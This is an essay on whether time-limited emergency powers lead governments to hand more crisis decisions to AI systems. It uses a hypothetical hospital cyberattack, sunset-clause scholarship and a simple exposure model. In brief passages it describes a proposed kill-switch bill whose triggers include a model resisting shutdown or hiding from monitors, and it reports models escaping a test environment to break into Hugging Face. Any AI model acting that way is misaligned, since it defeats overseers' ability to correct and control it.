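# Do Reversible Emergency Powers Lead to More Delegation to AI in Crises?

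## Emergency authority, AI systems and what "reversible" means

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government may use only in a crisis, such as a war, an epidemic or a large cyberattack. They let officials do things that ordinary law forbids or slows down. According to the Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive*, a US president who declares an emergency may, depending on the statute, summon militias, spend funds, seize private property or control imports and exports. Such powers often come with a promise that they will end, and ordinary rules will return, when the crisis is over.

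The promise that emergency powers can be reversed is at least as old as the Roman Republic. In an extreme emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, who had to preserve the existing constitutional order. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on authority held by AI systems far more capable than people, treats the Roman office as the closest historical parallel to a powerful system that accepts correction.

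Modern experience in the United States is less encouraging. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) complains that presidents have too often tried to turn powers meant for unexpected crises into blank checks. He and Joshua Braver, also a law professor, argue in a forthcoming chapter that many of these powers have become near-blank checks over time, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). The worry dates back at least to 1952, when Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

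AI systems now run code, make payments and operate other software, so a government in a crisis could hand decisions to them as well as to ministers, police or soldiers. It could also promise, as governments have long done with emergency powers, that people will take the authority back after a few months. The question is whether that promise makes such grants of authority easier to obtain, and so leads governments and institutions to hand over more decisions to AI than they otherwise would.

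### A hospital network under attack

In a hypothetical case, a large cyberattack spreads through a country's hospitals. An engineer takes twenty minutes to decide whether to disconnect an infected ward from the network, but the malware spreads further in two. The health ministry issues an order under an emergency statute that lets an AI system isolate hospital networks without human approval. The order lapses after six months unless the ministry obtains a renewal.

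Delegation to AI means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that a person or office would otherwise have to take or approve. If the system only flagged suspicious wards and the engineer cut the link, the system would be a warning tool and the ministry would have delegated nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, makes the same distinction between recommending an action and executing it. Permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and it removes a chance for someone to check the action first. In the hospital case, the ministry gives up that check to gain speed.

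The line is less clear in practice than in the definition. According to the same paper, routine approval without real scrutiny offers little protection, because a reviewer needs time, information and a practical ability to refuse. An engineer who approves four hundred isolation requests in one night has probably delegated the decision in effect, even if the log records human approval for each one. A count of formal grants will therefore miss some delegation.

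*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. That addition fits a ministry badly. The ministry can give the system authority over the network, but voters cannot dismiss the system and patients cannot usefully sue it, so the minister still answers for what the system does.

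The six-month order is also an emergency grant, meaning a legal authorisation, given because of a crisis, to do what ordinary rules forbid or slow down. The Miller Center distinguishes standing statutes, which a legislature passes before a crisis and an official activates by declaring an emergency, from statutes passed afterwards, such as the US Patriot Act of 2001. A grant is easier to get under a standing statute, because it takes only a declaration rather than a debate and vote in Congress. The Brennan Center for Justice counted 123 such US statutes in 2019. The hypothetical ministry also relies on a standing statute, so it needs no new law.

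A sunset clause ends an authority on a set date unless someone renews it. According to the UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* entry, its purpose is to give Parliament a second chance to decide on the merits after a fixed period. How much of a second chance Parliament gets depends on who may renew the authority. The operative sections of Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 had a 15-month limit, but the secretary of state could extend it by 12 months at a time, as the magazine Prospect reports.

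When a grant of emergency authority ends, reversion should follow, meaning a return to the earlier rules and practice. The rules can return as soon as the grant expires, but the earlier practice also requires engineers on shift who still know how to isolate a ward by hand, and the ministry may have moved them to other work in the second month.

Political cost covers the votes, bargaining, blame and legal risk that an official faces in obtaining or using an authority. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is an example of the bargaining. The government wanted pandemic powers for two years. Some MPs sought an earlier expiry, while ministers did not want to have to legislate again so soon. According to the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, the compromise was a renewal vote every six months. If the Commons voted no, ministers would have 21 days to make regulations ending the temporary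 provisions, apart from those in devolved areas.

The episode fits the idea that officials can gain power by accepting a time limit. It is weak evidence, though, because the government had a large majority and an epidemic under way, and it might have won its two years without the concession. The Hansard Society also calls the arrangement a "quasi-sunset". The powers would continue unless the Commons rejected them, whereas under a true sunset clause, powers expire unless they are renewed.

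### Authority for AI systems and powers over AI companies

Much of the public argument about AI and emergencies in 2026 concerns emergency powers over the companies that build AI, a different matter from the hospital order. One example is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or behaving in a way that its developer did not intend and so causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

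The bill applies only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill has no sunset clause for orders, so an order could last until the secretary lifted it or a court set it aside.

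Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill's emergency power might not have applied to that incident, since the emergency provisions generally cover behaviour outside structured testing, as Anadolu Agency noted at the time. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Support for the capability is a poor guide to how voters would feel about a particular shutdown order. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the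 session ended.

An order under the Kill Switch Act would take decisions away from an AI system, whereas the health ministry's order gives decisions to one. Evidence about how easily governments obtain power over companies does not directly apply to how easily they hand power to software, even when the same crisis prompts both.

The two can also conflict. Suppose the hospital system ran on a model that the Act covered, and the secretary shut that model down in month three. The delegation would end immediately, with the malware still active and the night shift gone. The bill would partly address this problem. When writing the shutdown rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require that operations can move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

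### More grants, broader grants, longer grants

"More delegation" can mean that officials make more grants. After the health ministry's order, for example, the energy ministry and the railways might ask for similar ones. It can also mean broader grants, which let the AI system cover clinics and laboratories as well as hospitals, or delete infected files and lock staff accounts as well as isolate networks. Or it can mean longer grants, as when the health ministry renews its order at the end of month six and again at the end of the year.

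A time limit could affect the number, breadth and length of grants differently. It might well increase their number, if reluctant legislators approve six months where they would have refused a permanent power. It could also broaden them, if the ministry offers a short term in exchange for a wide scope. It should shorten them, unless renewal becomes routine. Three six-month grants that actually lapse add up to eighteen months of delegation, which a single open-ended grant exceeds if it lasts into a nineteenth month. So even strong evidence that time limits increase the number of grants would not settle whether total exposure (the number of grants multiplied by their average length) rises. This measure also leaves out breadth, which may matter most to a patient whose ward has just gone offline.

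### Reversible on paper and reversible in fact

Tomašev and colleagues define reversibility as the degree to which the effects of a task can be undone. They count drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email or deleting the database as irreversible. They want tighter controls on irreversible tasks. Their definition concerns single actions, while emergency law mostly deals with whether an authority can be reversed, and a reversible authority can still permit actions with irreversible effects. The ministry's order may lapse on time, and an engineer can reconnect an isolated ward in minutes. But if a surgeon postponed an operation because she could not open the patient's scans, and the patient got worse, the order's expiry does not undo that harm. Residual harm is harm that remains after the grant has ended and the system is off.

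Voters and officials can also be wrong about how reversible a power is. The argument that time limits make emergency powers easier to obtain depends on people believing the limits will hold. A legislator who accepts the hospital order because it ends in six months is guessing that it won't be renewed, but hospital staff and patients are affected by whether it is.

American national emergencies can last much longer than the law suggests. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 limits a declaration to one year, but the president may renew it annually, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in effect. There are 54 active emergencies, up from 30 in 2013, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Ending one against the president's wishes now takes a veto-proof majority in Congress, and recent attempts to end the emergencies over the border wall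 and tariffs failed.

The number does not show how many of the 54 emergencies Congress would like to end. The Miller Center suggests that some long-running emergencies may be mislabeled ordinary delegations that Congress is content to leave in place. The number also does not show that legislators are naive, since anyone who knows the record can discount the promise.

Britain's pandemic law offers a smaller example. In 2022 ministers extended five of the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions, and Parliament voted on the extension only after it had become law. Ministers laid the regulations on 23 March and they took effect the next day. The Commons approved them on 29 March and the Lords on 25 April (UK Government, 2022).

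If legislators don't believe a time limit will hold, the ministry gains nothing from it. If they believe it and it does hold, the country may delegate more, but roughly in the way its representatives agreed to. The trouble comes when they believe in a limit that then fails.

### The debate in late 2026, and three claims

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published an article by Kevin Frazier on emergency powers and AI. At a conference Frazier had just attended, an employee of a leading AI company speculated that "swarms" of AI agents could take hospital systems offline, so people in the industry already imagine something close to the hospital case. Frazier argues that growing alarm threatens to make emergency powers normal before any AI emergency has happened. Many state emergency statutes were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind,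 but they cover almost any "man-made" disaster and let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. He wants lawmakers to narrow them in advance, with objective triggers, legislative approval and fixed expiry dates.

Frazier has powers over AI in mind, but a governor could also use a power to suspend regulations to lift a rule that requires an engineer to approve what an AI system does. His proposal also raises the main disagreement, which is about the effect of an expiry date. Frazier treats the date as a restraint on governors, but if reversible powers are easier to grant, it also helps win support for granting them.

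On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders escalated the rhetoric by calling AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. The Cato Institute conceded in a reply that he had invoked no legal power, but warned that such language could weaken the response to a real AI emergency.

Three claims need testing.

- Time limits make emergency grants easier to obtain, so officials make more of them. For the hospital order, this means that some legislators or cabinet colleagues would have refused a permanent version and accepted six months.
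- Emergency measures are better kept openly unlawful. On this view, which the legal scholar Oren Gross defends, the minister should switch the system on without authority, admit that this breaks the law, and ask Parliament, the courts or the voters for ratification, meaning approval after the fact. The law itself then never learns to accommodate the exception.
- Reversibility makes delegation to AI safer, because the ministry can watch the system work, find its errors and switch it off. This claim can be true together with the first one, in which case a time limit would make each grant less dangerous and the grants more numerous.

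## Why a time limit can make a grant easier to obtain

The claim is that time limits, which governments use to restrain emergency powers, can lead to more emergency power. In the hospital example, parliament would, on this claim, have refused a permanent order, so the six-month limit creates a delegation that would not otherwise exist. This goes further than the familiar complaint that limits on paper do not bind. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, names James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" as the classic source of that complaint in constitutional theory. If the six-month limit merely failed, the country would end up roughly where a permanent order would have left it.

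The argument has five steps:

1. A sunset clause lowers the harm that opponents expect from a grant, so they resist it less.
2. It splits the political cost of the grant between today and later renewals, and officials care less about costs that fall later.
3. It shields officials from blame, because they can describe what they did as temporary.
4. Officials therefore obtain grants in more crises.
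5. They then renew those grants more often than opponents assumed, so the total time under emergency authority grows.

Much of the reasoning behind the early steps of the argument comes from scholars of temporary legislation, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Jacob Gersen, the law professor whose analysis of costs matters most here, recommends temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks.

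### What each side gives up

Suppose some legislators dislike the idea of software cutting off hospital wards. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, explain why a sunset might reassure them. They get a second chance to contest the measure, when its supporters must make the case for keeping it. If they think the order does a fixed amount of harm each month, a six-month order also does a tenth as much harm as a five-year one. Even if they expect a 50% chance of renewal every six months, the order lasts twelve months on average and does a fifth as much harm as the five-year order.

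But a time limit also reduces supporters' gains in the same proportion, as *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) shows. If a law is worth v to its supporters in each period, and they weight a benefit one period later by δ, a number below one, then a permanent law is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ). A temporary law with no chance of renewal is worth only the first few terms. With monthly periods and δ at 0.99, the permanent order is worth 100v to the ministry and the six-month order about 5.9v. Gersen concludes that supporters should be willing to give up less for a temporary law. The ministry will put in less effort and call in fewer favours for an order worth a seventeenth as much. A sunset clause that weakens opposition and support equally might therefore make the order no easier to obtain.

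This argument works only if the time limit reassures opponents more than it puts off supporters, which is most plausible in emergencies. If the malware campaign lasts three months, the ministry gets nearly all the benefit it wants within the first term, while many of the opponents' fears concern the years after the attack. A short grant can therefore suit both sides.

But the same asymmetry complicates the fifth step. A ministry that got what it needed by month three has less reason to ask for a renewal in month six. Underhill and Ayres give a partial answer by arguing that people who benefit from a law, or come to rely on it, tend to join the campaign to keep it. Supporters who foresee this give up less by accepting a sunset than Gersen's simplest case implies.

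A time limit can also reassure opponents more than it should, because it does nothing about residual harm, such as injury to patients when the system wrongly cuts off a ward on its first night.

### Paying in instalments

Gersen divides the cost of a law into enactment costs and maintenance costs. Enactment costs come from the bargaining, committee stages and votes needed to pass the law. Maintenance costs come afterwards, when supporters have to fend off attempts to repeal or amend it. A permanent law has one large enactment cost followed by years of maintenance. A temporary law has to be enacted again if it is to continue past its expiry date, but he thinks its first enactment cost is "almost certainly" lower.

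Leaving maintenance aside, the temporary law is cheaper overall if

E1 + δᵏ·E2 < EP

where E1 is the cost of passing it now, E2 the cost of passing it again k periods later, and EP the cost of passing a permanent version. Say the permanent hospital order would cost the minister 100 units of political effort, and the six-month order costs 60 now and 60 at renewal. The minister saves effort only by discounting a cost six months away by more than a third. That is a steep discount, and it brings out the best objection to this step. Gersen himself reckons that for short terms, such as three years, officials would have to discount the future very heavily for the temporary law to come out cheaper. Six months is shorter still, and a minister who looks ahead at all can see the next bill coming.

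There are two replies. First, the minister who signs the order may not be the one who has to renew it. Gersen expects more temporary laws wherever turnover or term limits shorten legislators' horizons, and a government facing an election in four months has a very short horizon. Second, renewal can be much easier than the original grant. Gersen is writing about statutes, and renewing one in the United States requires both chambers and the president again. Many emergency powers are easier to extend, as the annual renewals of American national emergencies show. If renewing the hospital order takes a signature and adds 5 units, the total is 65 even with no discounting.

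Gersen points out that a time limit also gives opponents little reason to spend effort on repeal, since the law will soon end by itself and blocking its renewal is easier. So for the first five months the hospital order probably faces no organised campaign against it, and the ministry can build its routines around the system.

A separate dispute, mostly about taxes, is whether postponing a cost also hides it. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) objects that sunsets let members of Congress pass "low-cost legislation" and evade budget rules. The US tax cuts of 2017 illustrate this concern. Underhill and Ayres report a projected cost of $1.5 trillion over ten years, against $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates, and watchdogs suspected that Congress would extend the cuts anyway. *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (Yin, 2009) counters that, barring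 estimation errors, Congress counts the whole cost of a law with temporary effects but never that of a permanent one. Kysar replies that Congress writes its own budget rules and bends them when it wants to. An emergency grant to an AI system rarely has a budget estimate to dispute, so neither position applies directly. Yin's point does suggest that a renewal vote could force the ministry to disclose its costs, if somebody asks.

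The argument depends largely on whether a time limit makes the first vote easier to win. Gersen reports only "anecdotal evidence", in a footnote, that opponents find it easier to block a permanent law than an otherwise identical temporary one.

### Who takes the blame

Blame is the political cost that a time limit seems best suited to reduce. The abstract of *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013), a chapter of *Law and the Limits of Government*, lists reasons why legislatures pass expiring laws, including to reduce opposition from citizens and, in the case of taxes, to push the political costs of change onto future legislatures. Similarly, if the system disconnects the wrong ward, a health minister can say that the grant was a six-month measure, taken during an attack, that parliament was going to review anyway.

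Gersen gives a more sympathetic account of the same behaviour. After a frightening event, politicians often cannot or will not resist demands to act, and the public may overestimate the danger. A temporary law lets politicians respond without committing the country permanently, and gives the fear time to fade.

Alexander Hamilton thought expiry dates would expose politicians to public scrutiny. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, and in *Federalist* 26 he defended the rule because Congress would have to declare its view "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". Each vote would also give the opposition party a chance to warn the public. By his reasoning, a minister who wants the hospital system to run for five years would do better with a permanent order, which she would have to sign only once. With six-month terms she would have to sign ten times, and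 critics could list the system's mistakes at every renewal.

Gersen calls Hamilton's assumption plausible but by no means obviously correct, partly because legislators may examine renewals less closely than new laws. The minister also faces a different choice at renewal. If she lets the order lapse and a second attack follows, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas hardly anyone will notice if she renews it and nothing happens. Hamilton's protection therefore depends on people who are willing and able to object publicly to a routine extension. The time limit does little for the minister where such people exist, but elsewhere it protects her at the first vote, and fear of blame pushes her towards renewal at the later ones.

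### More grants, or the same grants with an expiry date

If a time limit makes each grant easier to obtain, officials should obtain more of them. Gersen makes a similar argument about lobbying. Legislators may earn less from each temporary law but can offer more of them, and smaller interest groups can afford temporary laws when they could not afford permanent ones. By analogy, a regional water company that could not get a permanent exemption from human-approval rules might well get one for ninety days. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, estimate that sunset provisions substantially raise a bill's chance of passing Congress.

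In a severe enough crisis, however, a time limit may not make a grant any easier to obtain. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post summarising an essay by Vermeule, describes the standard worry that urgency, fear and the instinct to rally round the flag lead legislators to vote the executive massive new powers whether or not it needs them. One of the essay's case studies is the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed without an expiry date on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks. The Patriot Act, in which about half the powers had a sunset, took six weeks. By Gersen's account, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act took about fifteen months, although it had only a three-year term. Congress moved fastest on the statute with no time limit, though three statutes on different subjects prove very little.

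When legislators would have granted a permanent power anyway, a sunset can only shorten it, as its defenders hope. A time limit can lead to extra grants only in crises of middling severity, bad enough for the ministry to ask for the power but mild enough for parliament to refuse a permanent one. After the hospital attack, parliament might grant or refuse a permanent power, depending on how many wards went offline before the vote.

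### Renewal and the ratchet

The fifth step matters most because shorter grants can offset an increase in their number. It has also been disputed the longest.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that emergency powers outlast emergencies. According to the Independent Institute, which promotes the book, he argues that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of American government, and that their effects lasted after each crisis had passed. His theory allows for some reversal. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* explains that the US government undid much of its expansion after the wars, but never all of it, so each episode left it permanently larger. This is called the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The surviving powers tended to become part of statutes,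 administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are sceptical. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises a related version of the theory, used by civil libertarians, in which each emergency leaves constitutional protections weaker and the executive stronger. They argue that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise and then stops them from falling, and that it makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who consent to the changes. Proponents cite the growth of executive power as evidence, but Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain it more plausibly than recurrent emergencies do. They add that some trends, such as the rise of individual rights, may have gone in the opposite direction.

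Higgs does offer a possible mechanism in the Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, where he describes a ratchet with several phases, each driven by opportunists inside and outside the state. Elsewhere he stresses legacies that never appear in a budget. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes a passage on how wartime service gave a generation of ambitious, educated Americans "a taste for power" that they kept when they returned to their law offices and classrooms.

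This only partly answers the objection. Opportunists and people who want smaller government exist in quiet years too, so Higgs still has to explain why the opportunists keep winning after a crisis. He seems to think they do not always win. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, a research programme sympathetic to his work, a crisis alone is not enough in his framework, and the ideological climate decides whether government grows or is checked. That climate might well limit grants to AI systems, since people who distrust the software can object again each time a grant expires.

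Posner and Vermeule have the stronger case against the general claim that every crisis leaves the state permanently larger. But the argument about time limits requires only that renewal be more likely than opponents thought when they gave way. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a more specific mechanism. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the underlying permanent policy, which returns if the temporary one lapses, and not on the temporary policy itself.

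For the hospital order, the underlying policy is that an engineer approves each disconnection. On the day of the vote, that policy is slow but workable. By month six, with the engineers in other jobs, it may no longer work at all. A legislator who still dislikes the AI system may now vote to renew it, because the grant has made the alternative worse. This can happen even if everyone acts competently and in good faith. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, likewise treat a temporary law as a possible "nudge", a gentle push towards a particular choice. The path dependence in their title means that an early step changes which later steps are attractive.

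Posner and Vermeule's point about rationality still applies, because people learn. If hospital grants keep getting longer for this reason, legislators should start to expect it. Gersen says that interest groups consider the chance of renewal or repeal when deciding how much to pay for a law, and opponents could do the same when deciding how hard to fight. If legislators are still repeatedly surprised, the most likely explanation for AI systems is that there is little record to learn from. Legislators voting on a new kind of grant in the middle of an attack have to base their estimate of how long it will last on something else.

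The record of other temporary laws is mixed. Gersen finds that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. According to a history he cites, every early American state riot act except Connecticut's was temporary, and legislatures let the temporary ones expire after one to three years. Congress let the assault weapons ban lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it. But Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. South Carolina first allowed the impressment of slaves in 1861 under a temporary law, as a compromise, and passed a permanent one in 1864. Congress kept most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act in March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month stopgap.

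Renewal may also be the right decision. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, a later reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule argue that political upheaval can do good and that emergencies have often freed governments from stagnation. If the hospital system isolates infected wards faster than people can and rarely makes mistakes, legislators who renew it because it works are making a sound decision.

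### When total exposure rises

The argument's conclusion depends on five quantities, which a small model can combine. Suppose a country faces N crises. If officials can only ask for a permanent grant, meaning one with no expiry date, they obtain it in a share q0 of the crises, and each grant lasts D months before someone ends it. Total exposure is then N·q0·D months.

Now let officials ask for a grant of T months instead, which they obtain in a larger share of crises, q1. At each expiry they renew it with probability r. Every grant runs for at least one term. A share r of them run for a second, a share r² for a third, and so on, so the average number of terms is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r). A grant therefore lasts T/(1 − r) months on average, and total exposure is N·q1·T/(1 − r). The number of crises appears on both sides and cancels, so exposure rises if

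q1·T/(1 − r) > q0·D

Suppose officials face ten crises and obtain a permanent grant in two of them (q0 = 0.2). Each grant lasts 60 months, for a total of 120 months. With a six-month limit, they obtain grants in six of the ten crises (q1 = 0.6). These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI systems.

| Renewal probability r | Average months per grant | Total months over ten crises |
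|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 360 |

Even with three times as many grants, the time limit cuts total exposure from 120 months to 72 when r = 0.5. If officials obtained a grant in every crisis, the total would only return to 120. The break-even point in this example is r = 0.7. Above that, the total rises quickly because the average grant length is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average length.

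The comparison is just as sensitive to D. If permanent grants last twenty years instead of five, two of them produce 480 months of exposure, and the six-month grants do worse only if renewal succeeds more than 92 percent of the time. Anyone who believes that permanent emergency powers almost never end should therefore favor sunset clauses, even ones that are often renewed. The argument against sunset clauses is strongest when the alternative to a temporary grant is usually no grant at all.

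Opponents' beliefs about r affect q1. Suppose opponents will tolerate a grant they expect to last 15 months or less and will fight anything longer. They guess that r is 0.5, so they expect a six-month order to last about a year, and they let it through in six crises out of ten. They expect a total of 72 months, which they consider a good result compared with 120. If r is really 0.8, each grant lasts 30 months, twice what they would have tolerated, and the total is 180.

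If opponents had known the true figure, they would have fought the order. If officials then obtained the six-month order only in the two crises where they could have obtained a permanent one, those two grants would last 30 months each, for a total of 60 months. The same clause, with the same renewal rate, therefore produces either half or one and a half times the exposure of permanent grants, depending on what opponents believed when they voted.

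Opponents can also overestimate r. If they expect it to be 0.8 when it is really 0.5, they block four grants that would have lasted a year on average, well within what they were prepared to accept. If the AI system would have contained the malware, blocking the grants harms patients.

Exposure can also rise without anyone being mistaken. Opponents who tolerate up to 25 months, and who correctly estimate r at 0.75, will accept grants that last 24 months on average. Six such grants total 144 months, more than the 120 under permanent grants. The country delegates more even though its legislators knew roughly what they were agreeing to, so a rise in exposure is weak evidence that anyone misled them.

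The least realistic assumption is that r stays the same at every expiry. Later renewals may be easier than the first, because by then the staff have changed jobs and the ministry has got used to the system. Suppose the first renewal succeeds half the time and each later one nine times out of ten. The average grant then runs for 1 + 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 6 terms, or 36 months, and six grants add up to 216 months. An opponent who had seen half of all earlier grants lapse at the first expiry would reasonably have guessed an average of twelve months, a third of the actual figure.

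## Do time limits win support for laws, and do the laws then lapse?

Ordinary American laws provide some real figures to compare with the invented ones in the ten-crisis example. Researchers have tried to measure how much a time limit helps a bill pass, and the history of security statutes gives a rough idea of how often Congress renews temporary powers.

### Bills in Congress

Fagan and Bilgel studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th US Congress (2007 to 2009), about 31 percent of which had a time limit. According to the summary in Underhill and Ayres, Congress passed about 13 percent of the bills with a limit and 5 percent of those without. The comparison is based on few laws, roughly 40 with a limit and 35 without.

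We can't tell from the gap alone whether sunsets help bills pass. A sponsor may add one because a bill is in trouble, in which case the raw figures understate the benefit. Or the end date may be customary for that type of bill, such as one that authorises five years of spending on a programme, and Congress may pass it simply because the programme needs money.

To get at the cause, Fagan and Bilgel needed something that pushes some legislators towards sunsets but has no other bearing on whether their bills pass. Economists call this an instrument. They chose the number of children a legislator has. Leaving out control variables, their type of model (a "recursive bivariate probit") has two equations:

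S* = a + b·Z + u

P* = c + d·S + v

Z is the number of children. The sponsor includes a sunset (S = 1) when S* is above zero, and the bill passes when P* is above zero. The terms u and v represent all other factors. They can be correlated, so the model allows for a hidden weakness in a bill that both leads the sponsor to include a sunset and causes the bill to fail. The effect of the sunset is d.

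The instrument is unconvincing. Parents of large families might think differently about laws that bind the next generation, but the link is not obvious. If the number of children barely affects the choice, the estimate rests on the assumption that u and v are normally distributed. Family size could also affect a bill's fate in other ways. Legislators with more children may be older, more senior or more often Republican, and Democrats controlled the 110th Congress.

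Children might even change how their parents vote. *Female Socialization* (Washington 2006) studied how daughters affect their legislator fathers' votes on women's issues, and legislators with more children have more daughters on average. This looks like a minor threat to the instrument, because the daughter effect is hard to find from the 110th Congress onwards and concerns how legislators vote, while the instrument has to be unrelated to whether their own bills pass.

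### Sixty percent of what?

Fagan and Bilgel estimate the average causal effect of a sunset on a bill's passage at "sixty percent", and at about twenty percent for bills that already include one. In this kind of model, an average causal effect is normally a difference between two probabilities, so "sixty percent" would mean 60 percentage points, which is inconsistent with the passage rates.

Congress passed only 13 percent of the bills with a time limit, so the time limit can have added at most 13 percentage points to their chances. These bills make up 31 percent of the sample, so they contribute at most 4 points to the average effect. For the permanent bills to account for the other 56 points, at least 86 percent of them would have had to pass if their sponsors had added a time limit. If the twenty percent figure describes the benefit to bills that had time limits, it can't mean 20 percentage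 points either, because only 13 percent of those bills passed.

The main figure is a much smaller effect if it is a relative increase, since a 60 percent rise takes a bill from a 5 percent chance to 8 percent. Underhill and Ayres seem to read it this way, though they take the twenty percent to be the effect of adding a sunset to a bill that already has a separate one. On that reading, my second objection to treating the figures as percentage points fails, but the first still holds.

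Even the relative figures are a little odd. Fagan and Bilgel's model assumes that legislators know how much a sunset would help a bill and choose accordingly. The benefit should then be largest among bills that have sunsets, but on the more natural reading of the twenty percent figure, it is smaller there.

If a time limit raised the number of emergency grants by 60 percent, the renewal rate would have to exceed 84 percent, instead of 70, before total exposure rose in the ten-crisis example. Time limits plausibly increase the number of grants, but the size of the increase is close to unknown.

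### An experiment with 1,639 adults

Underhill and Ayres assigned sunsets at random, which let them test whether a sunset itself changes support for a bill. In the autumn of 2019 they showed each of 1,639 US adults one invented bill and asked how much they supported it on a seven-point scale. The bill dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and had a liberal, neutral or conservative slant. Among the overdose bills, the liberal one legalised supervised injection sites, the neutral one trained people who respond to overdoses, and the conservative one raised penalties for possession.

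Some participants read a bill with no time limit. Others read that it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the health department certified that it had worked. Average support was as follows:

| | Liberal bill | Neutral bill | Conservative bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset | 4.75 | 5.64 | 3.54 |
| Five-year sunset | 4.49 | 5.56 | 3.87 |
| Five-year sunset unless certified effective | 4.68 | 5.50 | 3.92 |

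Across all the bills, the ordinary sunset changed support by −0.003 points (standard error 0.11), which rules out an average effect much larger than a fifth of a point in either direction. Only the conservative bills gained support, by about a third of a point. The difference between conservative and other bills was marginally significant in the simpler analysis and clearer once Underhill and Ayres accounted for participants' own politics.

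Liberals account for much of the gain. They became more willing to support a conservative bill when it had a time limit, while time limits did not raise conservatives' support for liberal bills in the same way. But when Underhill and Ayres pooled all the participants who had read a bill that went against their politics, time limits did not raise support. That group is the best match for the first step of the argument, that a time limit makes opponents in general more willing to support a law.

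The results on belief fit the argument better. Participants who read about a sunset thought Congress was less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. Among these participants, conservatives rated that likelihood at 3.60 out of seven and liberals at 2.93. So liberals, who trusted the expiry date more, also conceded more. Underhill and Ayres suggest that liberals may be making more errors about how long such laws last. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

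The experiment differs from a parliament voting on emergency powers. The participants came from Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and 77 percent had a four-year degree or more. The sample was large enough to detect an overall effect but too small for reliable results within subgroups, and Underhill and Ayres did not correct for running many tests. Every bill, including the permanent ones, promised a study of its effects and no new costs for the states, which may have reassured participants enough without a sunset. Participants were also not in a crisis, and a voter thinking calmly about Medicaid in 2019 may weigh an expiry date differently from a legislator whose local hospital went offline that morning.

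### How both results could hold

A sunset can help a bill pass without changing average opinion much, because passage can depend on a few votes. If 48 of 100 legislators support the hospital order and three opponents will accept a six-month version, the time limit decides the outcome, but the shift would be hard to see in a survey of the whole chamber. Sponsors presumably offer sunsets when they know of such colleagues, whereas a randomized experiment also puts them on bills where no opponent can be persuaded.

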